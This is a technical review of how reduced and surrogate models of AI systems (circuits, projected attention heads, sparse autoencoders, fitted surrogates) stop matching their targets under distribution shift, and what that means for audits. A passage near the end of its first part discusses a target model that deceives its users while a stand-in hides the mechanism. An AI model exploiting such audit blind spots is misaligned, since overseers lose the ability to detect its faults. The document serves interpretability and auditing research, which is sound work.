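# Reduced and surrogate models of AI systems, and whether their behaviour holds under distribution shift

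## What reduced and surrogate models are, and what distribution shift does to them

Reduced and surrogate models are simpler stand-ins for an AI system. Researchers and auditors use them when the system is too large to read, or when its owner only lets outsiders query it. A *reduced model* is a copy of the system with some parts removed, held fixed or replaced by simpler ones. A *surrogate model* is a separate model that is either fitted to the system's outputs or chosen because it resembles the system. The system being audited is the *target model*.

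*Faithfulness* is how closely a stand-in matches its target, and people always measure it on a particular set of inputs. *Distribution shift* is a change in the kind or frequency of inputs between fitting or testing a model and using it. Inputs like those used for fitting or testing are *in-distribution*, and others are *out-of-distribution*. For a commercial chatbot, the shift is usually from the prompts that testers tried before release (evaluation inputs) to the prompts that users send (deployment inputs). An auditor who works with a stand-in has therefore measured its faithfulness on one set of inputs but wants to draw a conclusion about another.

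GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a small example of the difficulty. It has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another. Researchers often test it on indirect object identification, in which a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to finish with the other. For example, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had picked out by hand 26 heads that seem to do this job. Researchers can check this by keeping those heads running and replacing the output of each of the remaining heads with its average over many prompts. Switching components off in this way is called *ablation*, and the part that stays on is called a *circuit*.

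Suppose an auditor wants to know when GPT-2 small names the wrong person, and studies a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads because that is easier to understand than the whole model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared this circuit's answers with the full model's. When the full model is right, the circuit agrees with it 99.5% of the time. When the full model is wrong, the circuit gives the same wrong answer only 15.2% of the time, and otherwise names the right person. An auditor who studied only the circuit would therefore miss most of the full model's errors. These errors are also rare (225 in a separate test set of 26,000 prompts), so a score averaged over all prompts hardly changes whether the circuit reproduces them or not. The auditor also has to draw conclusions about kinds of prompts that nobody tested, such as sentences that name three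 people or follow a page of other text.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are the models behind most current AI assistants. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what was already there, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, write one layer as

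$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention step has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

The attention step moves information between tokens. Several *attention heads* work in parallel, and each computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector at every position. For each position, the head scores the query against the keys at that position and earlier ones by multiplying them, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The grid of these weights is the head's *attention pattern*. The head uses the weights to mix the values and writes the result into the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and the values determine what it copies.

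The *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, processes each position separately. It maps the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number there, and maps the result back. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a *logit*. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction, and the gap between two logits measures how strongly the model favours one token over the other.

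Reduction is easy to carry out because the layers add their results. A researcher can delete one head's output from the sum, or replace it with a constant, and the model still runs. But every later layer reads the altered sum. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that copy names when a researcher switches off the heads that normally do so. The change in a model's behaviour after an ablation can therefore differ from what the missing part normally contributed.

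### Ways to build a stand-in

There are roughly six construction methods, and many real stand-ins combine two or three of them.

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | Inputs that shape the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove parts | The chosen components, running as in the target | All other components; a zero, an average or a value from another prompt takes their place | Prompts for choosing the parts and computing the averages |
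| Freeze parts | The values a part produced on one prompt | How that part would respond to any other prompt | Usually a single prompt |
| Project to fewer dimensions | The directions in which activations vary most | Directions with little variation, whatever their use | A sample of activations |
| Replace with a trained part | Everything outside the replaced part | The original part's own way of computing its output | The new part's training data |
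| Fit from outputs | The relation between input and output where someone queried it | All internal structure | The queries |
| Pick a similar model | Whatever the two models share through design or training | The target itself | The comparison that made them look alike |

The last column is the one that matters for distribution shift. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, reduced small transformers by projection. They collected the queries and keys that a model produced on 1,000 training sequences, used singular value decomposition (a standard way to find the directions along which a set of vectors varies most), and kept only the top few directions. A different sample could have given a different reduced model of the same target. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that such a copy might fail on unfamiliar inputs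 because a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the sample can still be the one the target needs when the input is unusual. Some reductions use no data, such as a rule that each head puts all its weight on the top-scoring key, but using no data does not by itself make the copy faithful everywhere.

A surrogate can be fitted to a model's outputs without access to the model's internals. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, query 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. For each model, it wrote a formula that imitates the predictions, with a median of 128 terms. On patients who joined the trial later than those in the training data, the formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. Such a formula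 can be used to compute what the target model will probably predict for a patient, but it doesn't show how a neural network arrives at that prediction.

### Faithfulness depends on the inputs and the measure

"This reduced model is faithful" is an incomplete sentence. Written out, the claim concerns an average disagreement

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\,d(R(x), M(x))\,\big]$$

between the stand-in $R$ and the target $M$, over inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, by a measure of disagreement $d$. Change $D$ or $d$ and the number changes. Papers on surrogates usually call the same property *fidelity*.

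Common measures of how well a reduced model matches its target include how often the two give the same top answer and how far apart their output probabilities are. For circuits, another measure is the average logit margin by which a model prefers the correct answer, scaled so that the target scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The 26-head circuit scores 0.956 when averages replace the outputs of the missing heads, but the same circuit scores only 0.644 when the replacement values come from another prompt. The choice of replacement values, or ablation method, can even reverse the ranking of two circuit-finding techniques, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several methods side by side.

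The score can also go above 1. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one automatically found circuit for the name task scored 1.486 because it favoured the correct name by a wider margin than GPT-2 small does. The wider margin is an improvement on the task but a failure of imitation, and the circuit reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors.

An average over $D$ also guarantees little about any particular part of $D$. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) claims that a circuit that is faithful on a set of prompts is faithful, to the same tolerance, on every subset of them, but this does not follow when faithfulness is an average. In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit for the name task does well on the task as a whole but badly on the prompts the model gets wrong. This matters for distribution shift because a shift can make a rare kind of input common without introducing any new kind.

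A surrogate should also be judged on what the audit is meant to measure. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a surrogate for HateBERT, an abusive-language classifier, in an audit for unequal treatment of different groups. After a few hundred queries, the surrogate's scores closely matched HateBERT's on individual texts. Estimating the accuracy gap between groups, which the auditors wanted to measure, took considerably more queries. Before that, the surrogate often got the direction of the gap right but its size badly wrong.

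### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

A stand-in model can match its target's outputs while computing them differently, just as two programs can sort a list correctly by different steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace a model's MLPs with *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate the MLP layers with fewer and more readable active units. For one chosen prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns and add a correction for the transcoders' errors. The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces the target's output exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

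To get evidence, the researchers push the activations in some direction in both models and check whether the later activations and the output change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement under such changes *mechanistic faithfulness*. They found that it held qualitatively on most of their prompts, with some deviations. They compare the surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away.

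Output matching also does not identify a single account of how the target works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* formally defines this problem, *circuit non-uniqueness*, as two different circuits both being faithful on the same prompts, with little overlap between them in the strong case. At most one of them can be a complete account. They may well behave differently on untested prompts, and an auditor cannot tell from the original scores which one to follow. Mechanism therefore matters under distribution shift, because there is more reason to expect a stand-in to stay right on new inputs if it reaches its outputs by the target's own steps than if it uses other steps.

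### Three questions that audits run together

A reduced or surrogate model may match its target on the tested inputs but not on new ones, and the target itself may behave differently on new inputs. A clean audit of a reduced model can seem to rule out both problems, but the auditor has usually measured only the match on tested inputs.

Under distribution shift, a surrogate can easily stop matching its target model even when the target still performs well. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close nested brackets and made simplified copies that agreed with them closely on familiar patterns. On bracket patterns they had never seen, the transformers stayed almost perfect, but the copies agreed with them less. On deeper nesting, the transformers' accuracy fell to about 75%, and the copies' agreement with them also dropped.

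A stand-in's value under shift depends on whether it still matches the target. If it does, the auditor can run the stand-in on new inputs to predict what the target would do, including any change in the target's behaviour. If it does not, but the target happens to be stable, the old test results still hold, as they would have without the stand-in. The direct way to check the match on new inputs is to run both models on them, which already shows what the target does. The stand-in is therefore useful as a predictor only on inputs where the target has not been run, and there the auditor is extrapolating from shifts that have been checked.

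Faithfulness scores are noisy, so measuring whether a circuit survives a shift also takes care. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds one circuit on each of two versions of a task's prompts, then runs both circuits on the second version. The first circuit fails only if it scores lower than the second by more than resampling the 200 test prompts would produce by chance. For surrogates, *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) treats an audit as temporary and limited to one fixed surrogate and one distribution of inputs. Retraining the surrogate voids the audit, and drift in the inputs weakens it.

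None of the three questions is about whether the target is right about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model can predict a phenomenon perfectly, and an explanation can describe the model perfectly, even if the phenomenon works differently from the model. A faithful description of a model also includes any noise the model has learned. For example, in the stroke audit, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships from the models without planted flaws, and 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables.

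### Two errors, and why one is worse

A stand-in can mislead an auditor by having a fault that the target lacks (a *phantom fault*) or by not showing a fault that the target has (a *hidden fault*).

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he asks readers to treat as preliminary, deliberately produced a transcoder with a fault that its target lacks. He trained it to imitate a tiny network that computes absolute values, on data in which one point recurred about 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a unit that fires for that point and produces its answer from memory, but the target has no such mechanism. An auditor who read the transcoder would wrongly report that the target had memorised a data point.

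Phantom faults waste time and can lead an engineer to repair something that was never broken. But each is a specific claim that the auditor can check on the target. Liu and Yang used a program to check the 1,089 checkable problems that GPT-6 Astra reported in the stroke models, and 15% were not in the model at all. In 69 of 72 runs, the same audit found the flaw that the researchers had planted, so the rate of hidden faults was low. However, the setting was favourable, because the auditor could query the target throughout, and the planted flaws were few in kind and large enough that a purpose-written script found every one.

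When a stand-in doesn't show a fault that the target has, the auditor has nothing to check, and the target goes into use with the fault still in it. For safety this is the worse error, and some common reduction methods tend to produce it. Methods that reward doing the task favour circuits that do it better than the target, and methods that reward average agreement gain little from reproducing rare mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave the model's errors half of the total weight while searching for a circuit on the name task. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The missing errors depended on heads left out of the circuit. When the researchers restored some of these heads at particular positions in the sentence, the share of errors that the hand-built circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and its agreement on correct answers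 fell by less than half a percentage point.

Circuits may reproduce errors less often than correct answers because errors are mostly close calls, where any small disturbance flips the answer, and not because circuits are specifically worse at reproducing errors. This seems right for some multiple-choice science questions. One circuit in a Llama model agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers overall, but on only 46.7% of those where the model's preference was as slight as it is on its errors. That is below the 54.9% agreement on the errors themselves. On the name task, however, the gap remained after the same adjustment. The pattern is also not universal, since one circuit for completing code documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers. The explanation matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because a copy that is unreliable on close calls still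 fails to reproduce the target's mistakes if the mistakes are close calls.

Barez and colleagues consider the case that worries safety researchers most, a target that deceives its users. Even if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a stand-in, the target may still have one, either in computation the stand-in dropped or in steps it carries out differently. Barez and colleagues recommend that a report state what its search covered, for example that a search of the top-scoring 10% of components and connections found no deception circuit. Under distribution shift, the report would also have to name the prompts used.

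## Controlled experiments on small transformers

It is hard to know which inputs are new to a commercial language model, because its training data may contain almost anything. A researcher who trains a small transformer from scratch chooses the training data and can keep one kind of input out of it. Friedman and colleagues used this control to test whether a reduced model stays faithful on unfamiliar inputs. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared each simplified copy with its original, both on familiar inputs and on the kinds they had withheld.

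### The bracket language

Most of their experiments use Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of balanced brackets. Every opening bracket has a later partner of the same type, and pairs never cross, so "({})" is balanced and "({)}" is not. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The training language has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10.

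The model reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. If that symbol is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent bracket that is still open. This rule holds at any length and depth, so a researcher can generate strings unlike any in training and still know the correct closing bracket. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

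Earlier work provided a hand-written algorithm that a two-layer transformer can use to solve the task. The first attention layer computes the depth at each position by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The first MLP maps each depth to its own direction in the vector space. The second attention layer then finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues trained models with two layers, one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional vectors, and these seemed to learn a similar algorithm.

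The training set had 200,000 strings, and each test set had 20,000. The *seen structure* test set had new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with different bracket types. The two *unseen structure* sets had patterns that never occurred in training, one with strings of up to 32 symbols and the other with longer strings. For the *unseen depth* set, the researchers drew strings from a language that allows 20 levels of nesting and kept those that reached a depth of at least 10.

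Unseen structure is a milder shift than its name suggests. The number of possible patterns grows so fast with length that almost every new string from the training generator has a pattern absent from the training set, and results on such strings were nearly identical to those on the long unseen structures. The seen structures are less typical, since none of those strings is longer than 30 symbols. A copy that matches its original on seen structures but not on long unseen ones has therefore failed partly on longer strings and partly on typical strings from the training distribution. The fitted copies also matched less well on the short unseen strings, a set that removes most of the difference in length. Only the unseen-depth test clearly leaves the training distribution.

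### Three simplifications of one attention head

The second-layer head does the matching, so Friedman and colleagues simplified that head and left the rest of the model running. Up to a constant scale factor, the head at position $i$ gives an earlier position $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_{j'}}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query and $k_j$ the key. All three simplifications change how the head arrives at these weights.

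The first is the projection described earlier, which the researchers fitted to the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. They kept the top $r$ directions as the columns of a matrix $V_r$, replaced every query $q$ with $V_r V_r^\top q$, and did the same to every key. With $r = 4$, the head can use only 4 of its 32 dimensions to match brackets.

Clustering uses the same 1,000 strings. The k-means algorithm sorts the keys into groups around central points and does the same for the queries. The head then uses the nearest central point in place of each key or query. This turns it into something like a lookup table, and a reader can write down which query groups attend to which key groups. With 16 groups, most groups held brackets of roughly one depth, and the query groups mostly pointed to key groups of the same depth. Someone reading that table would conclude that the head matches brackets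 by depth, with occasional confusion between depths two apart.

All-or-nothing attention gives a weight of 1 to the highest-scoring key and 0 to all the others. It is the only one of the three simplifications that uses no data. Researchers had already noticed that transformers trained on bracket languages put nearly all of their last-layer attention on one bracket, even without this change.

The comparison measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights of the copy and the original, which is zero when the weights are identical. It also measured how often the two models made the same final prediction.

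### Results on the bracket strings

Four dimensions were enough for the copy to match nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the copy diverged considerably from the original, which still handled them almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Anyone with only the copy would have concluded that the original generalises worse than it does.

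When the copies erred on short strings with unseen structures, they tended to put the most weight on a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of symbols between them, and the original model's keys and queries strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even. The copies kept this odd-or-even information but lost some of the information about each bracket's exact depth.

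On the unseen-depth test, where the originals were only about 75% accurate, an eight-dimensional copy made much the same mistakes as its original at shallow depths, with both attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, the original still handled many brackets correctly, but the copy did poorly. The copy could account for the original's errors at familiar depths, but not for its successes or failures beyond depth 10.

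All-or-nothing attention, by contrast, stayed faithful to the original model on both seen and unseen structures, so a researcher who had tested only those might well have trusted it. On unseen depth it also diverged, and there it was slightly more accurate than the original. In deep strings, the original often gives the right bracket the most weight but also gives some weight to other brackets, which makes its answer wrong. All-or-nothing attention prevents this by putting all the weight on the top bracket. An audit that relied on the simplified model would therefore miss this fault in the original.

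### Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on code because bracket strings have no meaning and only one rule. They trained somewhat larger transformers, with four layers and four heads per layer, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions whose brackets nest at most three deep. The unfamiliar inputs were functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and Java functions with deeper nesting. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time, for all 16 heads, and counted how often the copy matched the original's prediction when the original was right.

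Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the three unseen languages. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested, though the significance test used only three trained models.

The size of the gap depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which a model can often guess from the last few characters. It was larger for closing brackets, and larger still for names that had already appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head had an unusually large effect on these repeated names. Reducing it to 16 of its 64 dimensions cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on an unseen language. This head seems to be part of an *induction head*, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever came next. This kind of copying should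 work in any programming language, and it evidently carried over better in the original model than in the simplified one. Averaging over all heads and characters in an audit would have hidden this result, because most heads lost little when simplified.

Deeper nesting in Java produced no discernible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, unlike in random bracket strings, the surrounding text indicates which bracket comes next, so a simplified copy that no longer tracks depth can still answer correctly. Their appendix reports lower agreement at greater depth when closing brackets are scored alone. It also reports a somewhat larger gap when bracket types were assigned at random and more types were added, which removes the hints from context and so fits their explanation. The absence of a gap seems specific to ordinary Java scored over all characters, and is not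 evidence that simplified heads handle depth.

A smaller experiment on SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a sequence of commands, gave equally mixed results. In one test, the model had to use the verb "jump" in combinations after seeing it only by itself in training. The original model was right about 99% of the time, and the simplified copies matched it as closely as they did on familiar inputs. In another test, the sequences were longer than any in training. The original was right about 60% of the time, and the copies matched it slightly but consistently less well.

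### Why the copies stop matching

Friedman and colleagues' explanation is that the simplified copies lose features that account for little of the variation in the sample. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on incidental factors, such as how common the feature was in training and how hard it is to compute.

A little algebra shows how this would work in the projected head. Let $k_*$ be the key of the right bracket and $k_j$ the key of its closest rival. The original prefers the right bracket by a margin $m = q \cdot (k_* - k_j)$. With $P = V_r V_r^\top$, the copy's margin is

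$$m' = q^\top P\,(k_* - k_j) = m - q^\top (I - P)(k_* - k_j)$$

The subtracted term is what the dropped directions contributed. If it is larger than $m$, the copy puts the most weight on the wrong bracket. The singular value decomposition chooses directions to minimise the average squared length lost over the 1,000 strings, which does not determine whether the loss on some other string is smaller than $m$. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the keys and queries from deeper strings, the points for the new depths continued the pattern from the shallower ones but lay closer together. Their margins were presumably smaller, so a loss that would be harmless at depth 5 could change the answer at depth 12.

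The SCAN result also supports this account. Earlier researchers found that in models that pass the "jump" test, the vector for "jump" lies among those of the other verbs. In such models, a sample of training inputs already contains the directions needed to represent the new inputs, so a projection loses little.

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. For years they studied the retina by showing it bars and grids, but some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those experiments could not have revealed what these cells do.

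### Would a broader sample fix it?

One objection is that Friedman and colleagues should have included deep strings in the sample they used to fit their simplifications. The clusters would then have had centres for deep brackets, and the projection might have kept the directions that deep brackets use. They accept that this would probably help in some cases, such as clustering on unseen depths, but they did not run the experiment.

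Fitting the projection to a mixed sample may not be enough. Suppose that 1% of the vectors in the sample have a component of size 1 along one direction, and that every vector has a component of size 0.5 along another. The rare direction contributes $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.01$ to the average squared length and the common one contributes $0.25$, so a projection that can keep only one will drop the rare one, even if the answer on those unusual inputs depends on it entirely. A researcher can correct for this by adding more unusual inputs or giving them more weight, but has to know which inputs to add. A better sample also wouldn't fix all-or-nothing attention, which misjudged the model on deep strings even though it wasn't fitted to a sample.

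Experiments on *sparse autoencoders* test a related idea, that a learned simplification fails because it was trained on too little data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the *dictionary*. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. Researchers want such a list because language models seem to store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions (*superposition*), so single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

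The true concept values in a real language model are unknown, so *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic vectors $y = Az$, where $z$ is a list of concept values, nearly all of them zero, and $A$ maps $z$ to fewer dimensions. The experiment on the amount of data used 100 concepts, 10 of them active at once, and 47 dimensions. When concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. Every concept in the test had appeared in training, but the second-half concepts had been active there only when concept 1 was absent, whereas in the test they always appeared with it.

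The task was to tell from the autoencoder's description whether concept 1 was above a threshold. Descriptions from a classical algorithm, which was given the true dictionary and solved each input from scratch, allowed about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the information was recoverable. The autoencoders mostly failed to recover it, even with more training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues raised the number of training samples from 100 to 100,000 and measured how well the learned units tracked the true concepts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two common types of autoencoder levelled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.45, and a third fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A slower classical method that learns its dictionary without being told the answer rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 samples.

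These scores come from familiar combinations, so the autoencoders were already poor descriptions before any shift, and they became worse on the withheld combinations. In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the copies looked almost perfect until the inputs changed.

To find the source of the failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an autoencoder's dictionary and replaced the part that decides which directions are active with the classical algorithm. This usually made little difference, so the dictionary must have been wrong. One type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest units, learned a much better dictionary with 100 concepts but not with 5,000. At that scale, the classical method that learns its own dictionary also failed, about equally on familiar and withheld combinations.

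So a lack of data did not limit the autoencoders, at least in this setting. But the extra samples all came from the same distribution, with the same combinations missing. Neither study trained or fitted a simplification on a deliberately broader mixture and then tested it on a kind of input that the mixture left out. That experiment would show how far the reply holds, and it would take little compute on models this small.

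Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The classical method gave slightly better text classification than the autoencoders, but the team could test only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark of ordinary language withholds known combinations of concepts.

### A language model with known parts

Tests on artificial vectors don't show whether a simplification finds the right parts in a network trained on real text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose parts are known in advance. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a gate switches off all but the eight strongest at every position, so the MLP's output is always a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.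 Most of the neurons also seem to have a clear meaning. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the middle MLP, with as many units as the MLP has neurons and the same limit of eight active at once. A perfect solution was available. The autoencoder reconstructed the outputs well, with a normalised squared error of 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between each true neuron vector and the closest direction it had learned was only 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder for the same MLP did better on both measures, with an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.709. The autoencoder's similarity stayed between 0.365 and 0.469 when they changed the sparsity limit and tried two other designs.

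They also replaced the sparse MLP with an ordinary dense one with an eighth as many neurons, trained only to imitate the original's outputs. The imitation was fairly close, with an error of 0.078, but each dense neuron mixed the work of about 150 of the original neurons. One combined words for body parts, verbs after "they", the words that follow "together", and expressions of time. Someone who studied this dense MLP to learn how the original works would find units that the original doesn't have.

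Korznikov and colleagues did not test this on text unlike the stories. A description with the wrong parts might still predict the output well on new text. The experiments with withheld combinations give some reason to doubt that, because the autoencoders there also had wrong directions and did worse when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations. But those experiments used artificial vectors and were a much cruder test. The sparse model does show that low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a simplification has found the original's parts, even in a network that has learned from natural text and under conditions that favour the method.

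### When familiar inputs cannot settle what the target does

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studies differences among original models, rather than between a model and its copy. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings made of one type of bracket. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a model could classify them all correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. To see which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

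All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on the new strings they fell into distinct groups. One group counted brackets and another checked their nesting. A small third group, made up of one-layer models trained without a common penalty on large weights, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models cannot have used that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

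If they are right, the leftover mechanism has no detectable effect on any familiar input, so a researcher who removes parts that seem to have no effect would remove it. The reduced model would then match the target on every familiar string but not on the unfamiliar ones.

Ablation on familiar inputs was generally a poor guide to behaviour on new ones. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention, at the end of the string, separates the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all the others. Models that had such heads on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so the attention patterns helped to predict behaviour under the shift. But when the researchers ablated these heads, they found that some worked against the nesting rule. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with the effect on new ones.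 Researchers use this kind of test to choose the parts of a circuit, so the parts they choose may not be the right ones after a shift.

The forecasting method relies on a large group of models trained on the same data. Researchers must already know how these models behave on the new inputs so that they can learn which attention patterns go with which rule. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that attention patterns can differ between transformers that have learned the same bracket language, so a model may have learned a rule even if the familiar pattern is absent.

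Interventions can still be informative if they test the right thing. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes twelve networks that learned to predict how a system changes over time, on a task with a misleading shortcut. It estimates whether each network's prediction depends on the quantity that stays valid under the shift by swapping that quantity's internal value between inputs. This measure correlated at 0.97 with accuracy outside the training distribution. Six networks generalised and six failed, so the correlation probably shows little more than that the measure separated the two groups. That is still useful, because the measure needed no inputs from outside the training distribution.

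### Small models as evidence about large ones

The bracket experiments show that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs but not on others. The errors can go in either direction, with the projected copies understating what the original could do and all-or-nothing attention overstating it.

These experiments don't estimate the size of the gap in a large language model. The shifts they tested would not be shifts for a frontier model, which has been trained on plenty of JavaScript and Go. In Friedman and colleagues' study, the simplification was fitted to a sample of the model's own training data, so the same inputs were unfamiliar to both. A frontier model, by contrast, is trained on very broad data, but a researcher may fit the reduced version on a thousand prompts of one kind. Inputs can then be new to the reduced model and ordinary for the target, which is the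 situation in which the original bracket models generalised and their copies didn't.

The problem may be less severe on natural data, as it was for nested brackets in Java, because there are usually several ways to arrive at the same answer. Natural data helped least where the model had to copy a particular name from earlier in the text. An auditor may care about tasks of this kind, such as repeating a dosage or an account number correctly. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one head at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger discrepancies, but left that to later work.

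## Circuits cut out of language models and tested on changed prompts

A typical circuit keeps about one in twenty of a model's connections and ablates the rest, which is a far more drastic reduction than simplifying a single head. Researchers also tend to extract circuits from prompts that follow a few sentence templates, so even a reworded question can be unlike any prompt used to find the circuit.

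### How researchers extract a circuit

Because every component reads from the residual stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph with a connection, or *edge*, from every component to every later one. This graph has 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small and about a million for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

To find a circuit, researchers choose a task and write several hundred prompts for it. They pair each prompt with a near-copy that lacks the clue to the answer. In the name task, the near-copy replaces the repeated name with a new one, so the sentence no longer indicates the right person. For each edge, they replace what it carries on the original prompt with what it carries on the near-copy, and score the edge by how much the model's output changes. They average each edge's scores over all the prompts, keep the top few percent of edges and ablate the rest. If the remaining edges still do the task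 on fresh prompts of the same kind, the researchers study them as the model's mechanism for the task.

Testing every edge like this takes one run of the model per edge, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but not for a million edges. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the scores for a prompt from two ordinary runs and one backward run, which computes gradients. If an edge $e$ carries $a_e$ on the original prompt and $a'_e$ on the near-copy, and $L$ measures the output, then

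$$s(e) \approx (a'_e - a_e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_e}$$

This is a straight-line approximation, so it can be badly wrong when the swap makes a large difference. A refined version averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Some other methods delete edges one at a time and keep each deletion that barely changes the output. Others learn an on-off switch for every edge.

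In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao extracted circuits with both versions of the approximation, keeping 5% of the edges. They scored each circuit on the kind of prompt it came from, on a scale where the full model scores 1. With the refined version, all 69 circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. With the plain version, 17 of 59 scored below 0.3. A circuit that scores this low doesn't explain even its own prompts, so its failure on other prompts is not evidence about distribution shift.

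Averaging the scores assumes that the model handles every prompt in the set the same way. If one prompt in ten depends on an edge that the other nine don't use, the edge's average score is a tenth of its score on the prompts that use it, and the edge may be left out of the circuit.

### What to put in place of the removed parts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies of how models do particular tasks and found that no two used the same ablation method.

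The simplest replacement for a part's output is zero, but later components may never receive zero in normal use, so it can push the model into states that it would not otherwise reach. Adding random noise to the input has the same drawback. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or with the part's output on a near-copy of the prompt (swapped-input ablation) keeps the model closer to its usual states. Both methods delete only the information that varies between prompts. In the name task, every prompt ends just before a person's name, so with these methods the removed parts can still signal that a name comes next. The circuit then only has to supply the right name, whereas with zeros it also has to signal that a name comes next.

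The circuit therefore depends on the method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used the same discovery technique and cut-off on the name task with both kinds of replacement. The circuits averaged 353 edges with swapped inputs and 2,195 with zeros, and the larger ones were slightly less accurate (87.5% against 90.75%).

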